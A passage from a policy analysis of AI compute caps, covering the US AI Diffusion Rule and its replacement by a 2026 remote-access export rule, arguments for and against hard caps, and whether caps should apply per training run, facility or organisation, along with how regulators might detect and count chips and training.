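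BIS based the quotas on a forecast of how fast the largest clusters would grow, not on the size of any real cluster. It set each year's quota at the size forecast for the year before and published the quotas as a three-year timetable. The timetable implies that BIS expected the largest cluster to have about 40,000 H100s in early 2024 and 320,000 in early 2026, nearly tripling each year.

The lag would change if the forecast was wrong. If the largest cluster had started at 40,000 H100s but grown 4.5-fold a year, the rate Transformer quotes from Epoch AI for training compute, approved companies would have been about 19 months behind by early 2027. If it had only doubled each year, they would have caught up. BIS fixed the quotas up to 2027 in advance so that companies could predict them, and planned to review the quotas for later years annually. A quota tied to the largest cluster in operation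 would have kept the lag steadier but been less predictable.

The quotas alone would not have prevented large training runs, since 40,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. BIS therefore barred approved companies from training a controlled model outside the United States and the 18 allies without its permission, and from renting out chips to companies based elsewhere for that purpose. A controlled model was one trained with at least 10^26 operations whose weights the developer had not published. In effect, the rule capped the computing power used for a single training run in some places.

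That cap could also rise automatically. BIS exempted any closed model less capable than the best model with public weights, because an enemy who could download the better model would have no reason to steal the worse one. This part of the rule did follow the state of the art, although officials would have had to decide how to compare the models' capabilities.

### Where a company could put its chips

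Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a different approval, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. The final rule attached three percentages to it:

- A company could put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. The leaked draft had allowed 10%.
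- An American company could put no more than 50% outside the United States.

An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in countries such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use the whole allowance.

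These limits rise as a company acquires more chips, like the percentage caps that Larsen and Dean propose for research. A company that doubled its chips could double the number it kept in Saudi Arabia. The limits would have kept most of the world's compute under American and allied jurisdiction, but they would not have reduced the total.

BIS made no provision for a joint international project. A project run by the United States and its allies, which Belfield favours, could have bought chips freely. If a project included China, BIS would probably have refused to let it send chips there. MAGIC's supporters want a neutral site, but Switzerland was not among the 18 allies, so a project based there would have had to share the Swiss quota or apply for approval as a company would.

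### Objections and withdrawal

American chip and cloud companies campaigned against the rule before BIS published it. According to Transformer, Nvidia and Oracle warned that it would push foreign countries towards Chinese chips. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington policy group, argued that quotas would cost American companies sales and leave the market open to increasingly competitive Chinese suppliers such as Biren.

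Supporters of the rule replied that China could not supply that market. According to the researcher Konstantin Pilz, none of the 50 leading AI clusters used Chinese chips, and Huawei was struggling to make enough advanced chips for China itself. This was a good argument in January 2025 but a weaker one about 2027, because by then a country that expected to be refused American chips would have had two years to look for other suppliers, and Chinese manufacturers would have had a reason to expand. Transformer accepted the industry's complaint that the security requirements would be expensive to meet.

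Governments in the middle group objected to their placement. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies, and Poland and Portugal were among those left out. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. When BIS explained in May 2025 why it was abandoning the rule, it said the new requirements would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status, stifled American innovation and burdened companies with regulation.

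These reasons concern the sales and goodwill the United States would lose, not whether the quotas would have kept other countries behind. Such losses are hard to avoid when one country rations chips to everyone else, because most of the buyers it restricts are its own customers, and many are in friendly countries.

### From quotas to rented chips

BIS abandoned the rule before it had a replacement. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to sell computing to China.

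The government also began to allow some sales to China. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January caps a licensed exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers receive 400,000 of a chip, Chinese customers can receive up to 200,000. Because this quota is tied to domestic sales, it doesn't require a forecast, unlike the Diffusion Rule's timetable. But it limits China's supply only relative to America's, so both countries could buy ten times as many chips without breaking it.

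In March 2026, news organisations reported on a draft rule that would have brought back quantity thresholds of 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. BIS had not adopted it by November, when it issued a different kind of rule, aimed at rented compute.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the new rule, which took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, a company from China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. ChinaTalk puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would perform just under 10^25 FLOP in a year. The data centre needs a licence if it starts selling that much access later, and those already doing so had 90 days to get one.

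This is a licensing threshold, because BIS may approve any amount above it. It could still deprive China of a lot of compute. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to some 1.2 million H100s. In its model, every additional 10 percentage points of this rented compute cut off by the rule would delay China's most advanced compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Cutting off half would therefore extend the US lead by about six months. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and it expects the gap in model capabilities to be narrower than the gap in compute, since Chinese companies can learn from American models or steal them.

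The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. According to the National Law Review, BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. A data-centre owner contesting a penalty could cite the agency's earlier advice in its defence.

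### Who holds the chips

A regulator that sets chip quotas has to decide whose quota each chip counts against. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security looked at where the chip's owner and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters, so a Chinese company could not avoid the limits by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. For small orders, it treated the ultimate parent as the customer, so a company could not claim 1,700 H100s for each subsidiary. If one company owned the chips in an approved data centre and another operated them, both needed approval.

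The November rule applies the same test to the user of the chips. If a company with a Chinese parent rents enough of a data centre, the rented capacity counts as Chinese access, even if a Malaysian company owns the data centre. It is less clear how much further the test goes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as covering companies owned or controlled by Chinese individuals or organisations, wherever their headquarters are.

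The rule adds up capacity across data centres only if they share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres might therefore stay below the threshold at all of them. It could hardly train one large model on them, but it could use all 7,000 chips for smaller experiments or customer services. ChinaTalk adds that the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia.

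### How owners report their use

Under the 2025 rule, approved companies would have reported every February and August how many chips they had in each facility, including those delivered but not yet installed. BIS could have inspected their records on site. Companies with national approval would also have had to explain how they could show that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers, the method Aguirre suggests for locating chips. The reports would have left gaps, since BIS planned to check compliance with the 50% limit on American companies only on the two reporting dates.

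BIS required a purchase order with each application for an ordinary licence, which normally lasted one year. Without these conditions, a company could have reserved part of a country's quota for chips it might never buy. BIS also promised to publish how much of each quota remained.

The November rule relies more on suppliers. They must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. They also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier reports them every month, naming the buyer, its ultimate parent, the quantity and the TPP. BIS can use these reports to see where chips went, but it would still depend on the data centre to learn who was using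 them a year later.

### Bargaining over exceptions

The 2025 quotas let the United States offer larger quotas in return for concessions. A government could double its quota by giving security assurances. A company could get a much larger one by accepting outside audits, round-the-clock guards and background checks for staff. It also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment, which helped shut Chinese suppliers out of other countries' markets. Companies with national approval needed an arrangement between their government and Washington, and BIS could revoke the approval if either government ended it.

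The quotas' terms were public, whereas BIS will consider licences under the November rule case by case. ChinaTalk notes that BIS has named no factors for deciding who may sell computing to Chinese companies. For chips going to the five listed countries, officials will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. Case-by-case review gives officials more freedom to respond to a particular risk than a fixed quota would, but companies cannot tell in advance how much they may buy. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without a decision.

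One exception in the November rule could undo much of it. Chinese companies may rent unlimited computing power if they use it only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social network. DayOne, which runs two of the largest data centres serving Chinese customers in Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance. The company could claim that it used the chips only to recommend videos, and BIS would have to establish whether it was also using them to train a language model.

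## The case against hard caps

American companies and foreign governments opposed the AI Diffusion Rule mainly because they would lose sales, chips or standing. Other critics object to hard caps in principle, and their arguments would still apply if every country accepted the same limit. Most of them agree that compute is worth measuring, but they disagree with cap supporters about what a government should do when a developer uses a lot of it.

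### Compute as a filter

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) connects compute to risk in three steps. More training compute usually means fewer prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean greater abilities, and greater abilities usually mean greater risk. None of these links is perfect, and the last also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. If, for illustration, the correlation is 0.8 at each step and nothing else connects compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

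Heim and Koessler conclude that the rougher a measure is, the milder and more reversible the rule attached to it should be. They say a developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government and test its model, and the test results should determine which precautions it must take. Other laws use easily measured numbers in this way, such as the EU law that requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create. The EU's AI Act also lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, which a hard cap would not allow.

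Pistillo and colleagues also regard a threshold as a reason to examine a model more closely. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that current thresholds are much use even for that. She headed a research lab at Cohere, an AI company that made the same argument to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. She points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that small models were regularly beating much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. She would judge models on several measures and move the threshold automatically so that it always caught the same percentage of each year's models. That works for choosing which models to examine, but a cap set the same way would ban the top few per cent every year whether or not they were dangerous.

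Reasoning models have made the objection stronger. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing compute spent on training with extra compute spent on each answer, counting both in powers of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual compute for each answer might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). That would take it from MIRI's ceiling almost to Aguirre's without any more training. Ord cautions that many methods reach a point where extra inference stops helping, but developers are quickly raising that point. He suggests that a lower threshold could apply to models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though he admits this would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

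*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor or control AI models while they run. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. So a government that limits only training misses part of the danger, but it can't count on controlling a dangerous model after training either. Supporters of caps can cite this difficulty of control as a reason to prevent such models from being built.

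Their best reply to the filter argument is that the closer look may not settle whether a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. It also reports that Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries must. They accept that nobody can yet fully show how a model reaches its conclusions. Until someone can, a strict requirement to prove safety would have much the same effect as a cap.

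Supporters also have an answer to Hooker's point about small models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, notes that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A small new model can beat a large old one and still be well behind the frontier. Aguirre's limit on running speed is meant to address reasoning, although he set it high enough to leave a lot of room.

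Heim and Koessler themselves allow for firmer rules when a threshold is so high that it affects only a few wealthy companies. This exception fits Aguirre's cap better than MIRI's, which dozens of models had already exceeded by mid-2025. But a higher cap is more likely to let a dangerous model through, so a cap that avoids their objection may give less protection.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose basing regulation on the company rather than the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what such a developer would have to do, which could range from only publishing safety information to undergoing constant inspections, as nuclear power plants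 do.

Some critics of hard caps compare AI companies with banks. A batch of medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. An employee could sabotage an AI company's safety systems, or a foreign government could steal its training methods, and counting FLOP would not reveal either. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons could be combined with a much weaker model that has such knowledge.

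Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to become harder to define:

- If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, is all the compute that runs it training compute?
- If a model above the threshold invents a better design, and the developer uses that design for a smaller model, does the smaller model count as above the threshold too?

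Regulating companies rather than individual models could avoid much of this. A regulator could require each company to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it was training or running, without having to decide what counts as a new model. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under a $1 billion threshold, but courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, and so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to spot.

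This is a good argument against relying on a limit for each training run. It is weaker against caps in general, because a law that applied to large developers could still cap their chips, or the share of compute they spend on research, as Larsen and Dean propose. If the law required only disclosure, a company could report everything honestly and still build the system that cap supporters fear.

The spending threshold would also exempt some large projects. H100s cost about $31,000 each in 2025, so a developer could have bought about 32,000 of them for just under $1 billion. At 40% utilisation, these would perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, about twenty times what it took to train GPT-4. Spending on salaries and electricity would lower that total, but it would still be far above MIRI's ceiling. A law about companies might also exclude a government's own laboratory, which a treaty could cover.

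Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might cover too little if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. Governments might then need strict rules on who could use or possess powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Supporters of caps can reply that it is better to act earlier, while the rules need to restrain only a few companies.

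### Audits that can halt development

Scholefield and colleagues propose a compromise called a conditional AI safety treaty. A developer could exceed a compute threshold, but government AI safety institutes would examine its model at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian AI, and the United States and China would both need to join.

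The institutes would set and revise the threshold. An international laboratory would get no exemption, so it would face the same audits as a company. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, under which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and no one, including that laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

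The compromise addresses the main complaint about crude proxies, because auditors' findings about a model would determine whether its developer had to stop. Checks during training would also give more warning than a test of the finished system, which partly answers Scher's worry that developers will recognise a dangerous model only after building it.

But the proposal is ambiguous about the burden of proof. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet the proposal requires a pause if they determine that it does. Current tests will often leave them unsure. If work must stop in those cases, the threshold will act much like a cap until the tests improve. Allowing work to continue would mean that the treaty gives little protection against a danger the tests miss. Cap supporters would want work to stop, and the drafters would have to make that requirement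 explicit.

Testing models also raises the question of whose results to trust. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may get the deepest access only to models developed in their own country, and would have to accept one another's results. The United States would then depend on a Chinese institute's assessment of Chinese models, whereas under a hardware cap American inspectors could at least count the chips themselves.

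### Lost benefits and ordinary computing

A cap that prevents dangerous AI may also prevent AI that would have cured diseases or made people richer. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the most advanced models are especially likely to be good at defence, so society may need them to protect hospitals and power grids from attackers using weaker models. Supporters of a halt reply that it would spare specialised systems and existing models, and would only delay other benefits. But a patient who dies during a ten-year halt would not benefit from a cure found afterwards.

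The loss from delaying more capable AI is hard to estimate because it depends on what models that nobody has built would have done. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 60 million more deaths. That is about 0.75% of the people now alive, so the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many of them in expectation. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, the halt would have to lower that chance by almost four points.

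Scher and colleagues start from a risk of around 10%, so a halt that removed most of it would pass either test, and would pass more easily if future generations were also counted. The case for a halt is much weaker for anyone who thinks the risk is below 1%, or who expects the halt to collapse and the race to resume with better chips. The calculation also leaves out economic losses that don't cause deaths.

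Critics also object that caps would burden people who use their computers for something other than AI. Under MIRI's draft, a university would have to send its 24 H100s to a monitored facility even if it only ran climate simulations on them. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter to which Ball has contributed, makes a similar point about identity checks. Because checking every data-centre customer would be a massive burden, lawmakers usually limit the checks to customers who rent enough compute to train a very large model. If developers learned to spread one training run over many data centres, each supplier might see too little of it to notice. The government would then have to check many more customers or accept that it would miss some runs.

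Supporters can reduce this burden by setting the limits higher. A licence for every 1,000 connected H100s, as Aguirre proposes, would affect almost no university departments. MIRI could raise its limit of 16 only by also raising its training ceiling or by tolerating more cheating. Controls on inference would intrude further. Ansari notes that checking individual requests to a model affects its users' privacy much more directly than checking a training run.

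### Whether governments could run it

Hooker points out that governments have few technical staff who understand AI, as do Ball and Ramakrishnan. Friedman makes the broader argument that a state good at one task may be bad at another, and says Plan A wrongly assumes that China and the United States each have the other's strengths. China can direct companies, land and electricity, but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger courts and private experts, but its president can't simply rearrange privately owned data centres. Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

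He adds that Plan A would go from prototypes to accounting for about 99% of the world's AI compute in roughly three years, although by its own assessment much of the necessary work has not started or is behind schedule. Plan A estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also want something in return for cooperating, because each has influence over the supply of chips.

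A treaty to cap AI computing power is unlikely soon. The current American government isn't seeking one, and President Trump dismissed guardrails in September 2026, which leaves little room for a binding limit. Nvidia campaigned against the chip quotas of 2025 and would have even more to lose from a worldwide cap.

ARI (2026), an advocacy group, claimed in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models, on criteria it had not specified. If so, Washington can already stop a company from releasing an AI product, even though it publicly rejects guardrails, but it has no published rule for doing so. However, blocking a release is easier than policing training, and American officials can't do either in China.

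A cap might also need fewer experts than the alternatives. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and warns that this growth could strain regulators. Auditors would have to examine all of those models and judge how dangerous they were. Officials enforcing a cap would mostly count chips and operations, and Friedman accepts that large data centres and chip production are easier to observe than ordinary software development. The advantage shrinks if a treaty also restricts research, as MIRI's does, because inspectors must then judge the content of that research.

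Supporters of caps also expect political will to change. Scholefield and colleagues think people may respond only after AI has caused concrete harm, and they want governments to collect incident reports so the evidence is available. Friedman replies that alarm does not create legal authority or trained inspectors. He would start with narrow obligations, such as crisis hotlines, advance notifications and limited inspections of civilian data centres, and build on them gradually.

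MIRI's plan also begins with small steps of this kind. Friedman treats a grand bargain as a distant possibility, while Scher and colleagues want the full halt in place before anyone can build superintelligence. If superintelligence is only a few years away, Friedman's gradual approach may be too slow. But governments that had spent those years practising inspections would be better able to enforce a cap if they decided they needed one.

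## Which unit to cap: a training run, a facility or a whole organisation

The unit of a cap determines which chips and operations officials add together. A company with 50,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Under a per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, that is enough for about 155 training runs at the limit. The company could not train a very large model, but it would keep all its chips and could use the runs to test new methods. A competitor with ten times the chips could do ten times as many runs, so a per-run cap limits danger in absolute terms but does almost nothing about the companies' relative power.

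A per-entity cap has nearly the opposite effect. With a quota of 25,000 chips, the company would have to give up half its stock, but it could use the rest for one run of 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 78 times MIRI's ceiling. The quota would have to be about 320 chips to stop the company from reaching 10^24 FLOP within 90 days, far too few to serve the public.

A cap of 5,000 chips per facility would let the company keep all of them if it spread them over ten sites. Each site could still perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Such a cap reduces a company's total only if something else, such as a shortage of electricity or building permits, limits the number of sites.

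### What counts as one run

Suppose the company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then spends another 10^24 improving it. If these count as two runs, the company has obeyed the cap, and it can continue until it has put all 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP into the same model. A per-run cap therefore needs a rule for how much of the compute spent on earlier work counts towards a model's total.

Aguirre's count stops where a person has significantly changed the input. Under counting rules posted on an online forum in 2023, a developer would instead add up every computation in a model's history since September 2021. The total would include the computation used for any earlier model the developer started from, any model that generated the training data, and the ancestors of those models. A developer could skip this accounting only by starting from random numbers and using data that provably existed before September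 2021.

These rules add a model's training compute to that of its ancestors, so they do not combine models just because one company owns them. If a company trained a base model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and used another 5 × 10^22 to make each of ten specialised versions, each version would total 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and be legal. If the company then trained another model on the outputs of all ten, that model's total would be at least 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would break the cap.

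The strict count would also catch developers who are not trying to evade the cap. AI models have written a good deal of the text published on the web since 2021. If a university's training data included a few pages by GPT-4, a literal reading would add GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the total for the university's small model and put it at twenty times MIRI's ceiling. Regulators would probably have to exempt small amounts of public text, and developers would then dispute what counts as small.

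The 2023 rules also adjust for number formats, because an operation on more precise numbers usually contributes a little more to training. They count an 8-bit multiplication as one standard FLOP, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and one in a common 4-bit format as 0.7. A ceiling of 10^24 standard FLOP would allow about 1.4 × 10^24 of the 4-bit multiplications or 8.3 × 10^23 of the 16-bit ones. These weights are negotiable, and the rules recommend basing them on experiments that train the same model in different formats. Without weights, a developer could get a slightly better model from the same allowance by using more precise numbers, though the run would take longer.

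### What counts as one facility

A law could define a facility as a building, or as a group of chips that work together. President Biden's 2023 order took the second approach for cloud providers, requiring reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The company's 50,000 chips have a combined peak of about half that number of operations per second, so the order would not have covered them even if they were all in one building.

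Definitions based on fast connections are becoming less useful. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, over connections of 400 gigabits per second or more in a modern data centre. With newer methods such as DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps. The sites then average the changes and continue training from the result. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), these methods often let copies synchronise up to 500 times less intensively.

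Leading companies already train models across several sites. OpenAI used multiple data centres for GPT-4.5, as Google did for Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart they were. Kryś and colleagues also describe INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents. The chips were linked by ordinary internet connections and synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Models trained this way scored worse than others of similar size, but their developers were mainly trying to show that it could be done.

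Distributed training methods had improved by 2026. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes Covenant-72B, whose developers compressed the updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data. A new version of DiLoCo tolerates hardware failures and lets developers mix different chips in the same run.

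Scattered training still wastes compute, mainly because copies of the model that have learned from different data do not average perfectly. In the runs Rahman modelled, this problem alone wasted between 10% and 85% of the compute. A cap in FLOP would count the wasted operations too, so a developer who scattered a declared run would get a weaker model for the same allowance. But Rahman, who works at MIRI, concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed MIRI's training ceiling using only clusters too small to need registration. He recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, since memory limits the size of the model a cluster can hold.

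Companies also have a lawful reason to spread their chips across several sites. The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. That much power is very hard to get in one place. An analysis by Sevilla and Troynikov, cited by Rahman, found it feasible to connect 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre and run them as one 10-gigawatt system. A cap on each building would restrict a company that kept its chips in one place, but not one that used a system like this.

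MIRI's draft addresses this by legally defining networked chips as one cluster, wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to prove that two sites had worked together, and Rahman doubts they always could, even after finding one of the sites. The broader definition also covers ordinary cloud services, whose data centres constantly exchange data without training anything.

### What counts as one entity

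A regulator can handle company groups by counting all subsidiaries towards their ultimate parent, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did. Cloud computing is harder, because one company owns the chips and another uses them. Suppose a company uses 50,000 chips, of which it owns 30,000 and rents 20,000. If only ownership counts, its total is 30,000 and it can rent more without limit. Counting only use would instead give a total of zero to a cloud provider that rents out a million chips, even though it could stop renting them out and train its own models on them.

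A regulator could count rented chips towards both the company that owns them and the company that rents them. This works for a cap that applies to each company separately, but not for a quota that divides a fixed national total, because 20,000 rented chips would use up 40,000 chips of that total. The regulator would also have to count how long the chips are rented, because a company that rents 20,000 chips for nine days out of 90 uses as many chip-hours as one that rents 2,000 for the whole period.

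Cloud providers already keep the billing records needed to total each customer's computing use, and Ansari rates those records as usable now. He describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at its data or code, and issue warnings as it neared a limit. Providers would have to share their totals, since a customer could otherwise spread its work among several of them. Nobody has organised that sharing, so Ansari rates identity checks on customers as a near-term option rather than one usable now.

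A company could also obtain the results of computation without renting any chips, by having another company generate training data and send it the best examples. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies under their compute rules agree not to buy AI-generated data. A per-entity cap would need a similar promise, which would hurt small companies whose lawful business is making such data.

If a company and a partner each own half of a joint venture with 20,000 chips, a regulator could assign 10,000 to each, all 20,000 to each, or all of them to whichever partner directs the work. Dividing the chips keeps the national total correct. Assigning all of them to both partners is safer if the aim is to limit each partner's power, because either might be able to use the whole cluster's results.

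A cap on countries would include government laboratories and armed forces, but inspectors may not be able to count their chips. One commenter on the forum version of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* thought that national security agencies would resist opening classified sites, and another replied that chip tracking could keep large numbers of chips from reaching those sites.

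Some training may have no responsible entity. Kryś and colleagues call training "decentralised" when volunteers contribute the chips and nobody is in charge. Nobody has fully achieved this yet, but some start-ups are aiming for it. At its peak, the science project Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics processors contributed by volunteers. A per-entity cap would apply separately to thousands of people with a few chips each. A per-run cap would at least prohibit the resulting model, even if nobody could be ordered to stop training it.

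### Charging a joint project to its members

Suppose five countries each lend 10,000 H100-equivalents to a joint project, giving it the same 50,000 chips as the company. If the members pool their quotas under a per-entity cap, the treaty counts only the 10,000 chips each country lent against its quota. The treaty could instead count all 50,000 against every member's quota, because each of them gets the finished model. The second rule reflects the power they gain, but a country with a quota of 50,000 would have none left for anything else, and few would join.

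Dividing a model's training compute among the project's members makes no sense under a per-run cap, because the model would be exactly as dangerous as if one country had trained it. If the project put all 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP into one model, each member's share would be 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With 156 members, each share would be slightly less than 10^24 FLOP, and the model would appear to comply with MIRI's ceiling.

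A per-facility cap doesn't set a total to be divided either. The project would have to spread its chips over several sites, as any company would, unless the treaty exempted its headquarters.

### Finding the chips and their owners

Inspectors can find out who owns a chip more easily than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the facilities housing only 15% of the chips, though it searched just for large facilities. This favours caps on whole organisations, at least for well-known companies. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips still have no known owner.

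Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as limits get lower, the search for existing hidden chips would fail first, while governments could still track new ones. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The company's 50,000 chips would therefore be easy to spot if they were all in one place. Inspectors would need sales records, building permits or an informant to find a site with a few hundred chips, and small sites leave fewer traces of any kind.

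MIRI says that once inspectors know where a data centre is, they could visit, count the chips and install cameras almost immediately. Chips that report their own location would reduce the number of visits, but a well-resourced owner could extract the secret key from a current chip and fake its reports.

### Telling training from use

A per-run cap requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing, as does a per-entity cap that exempts chips used to serve customers. Without that exemption, a per-entity cap would restrict a lot of harmless work. If a company used 40,000 chips to answer customers' questions, a quota of 25,000 would force it to cut that service even if it stopped training altogether.

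Training and inference have different patterns of power use, which can be seen from outside a site. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, with pauses in which a site's power falls within seconds towards 20–25% and then recovers. Power use in inference varies irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power use of a site with one dominant training run, several smaller runs and some fine-tuning, and compares it with that of the same site when inference replaces the dominant run. The method looks for the regular rhythm of the largest run, and the smaller runs have weaker rhythms in the same range. If a company carried out many permitted runs at once, there might be no dominant run to find, and a power meter could not show whether the runs were separate models or stages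 of one.

Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to find large sites but not, on its own, to identify AI training, and he found no published study of how often it raises false alarms. Software that also uses data about network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose owners cooperated. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such software on disguised work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), published two months later, starts to address this with tests on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as inference or as something other than machine learning. The paper also describes WAVE, a system that recognises inference with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% to the chip's work, which is far too much for continuous monitoring.

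Other researchers want to record the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic in a way that rival countries could trust. The device is still a schematic design. Its records would show what entered and left the cluster, but inspectors would have to decide whether the work was legal.

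The unit also determines how accurately computing power must be accounted for. A run of 10^24 FLOP is 1/155 of what the company can do in 90 days, so an accounting error of 0.65% could conceal one. The 6% error that Larsen and Dean hope to achieve with their audits could conceal nine. Under a quota of 25,000 chips, the same 0.65% error is only about 160 chips. A per-run ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to police than MIRI's, because a single violation would take nearly two-thirds of the company's chips for the whole 90 days. A low per-run ceiling is hard to trust unless inspectors can also account for almost every chip, which is why MIRI combines its training limits with a register.

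### Limits built into the chips

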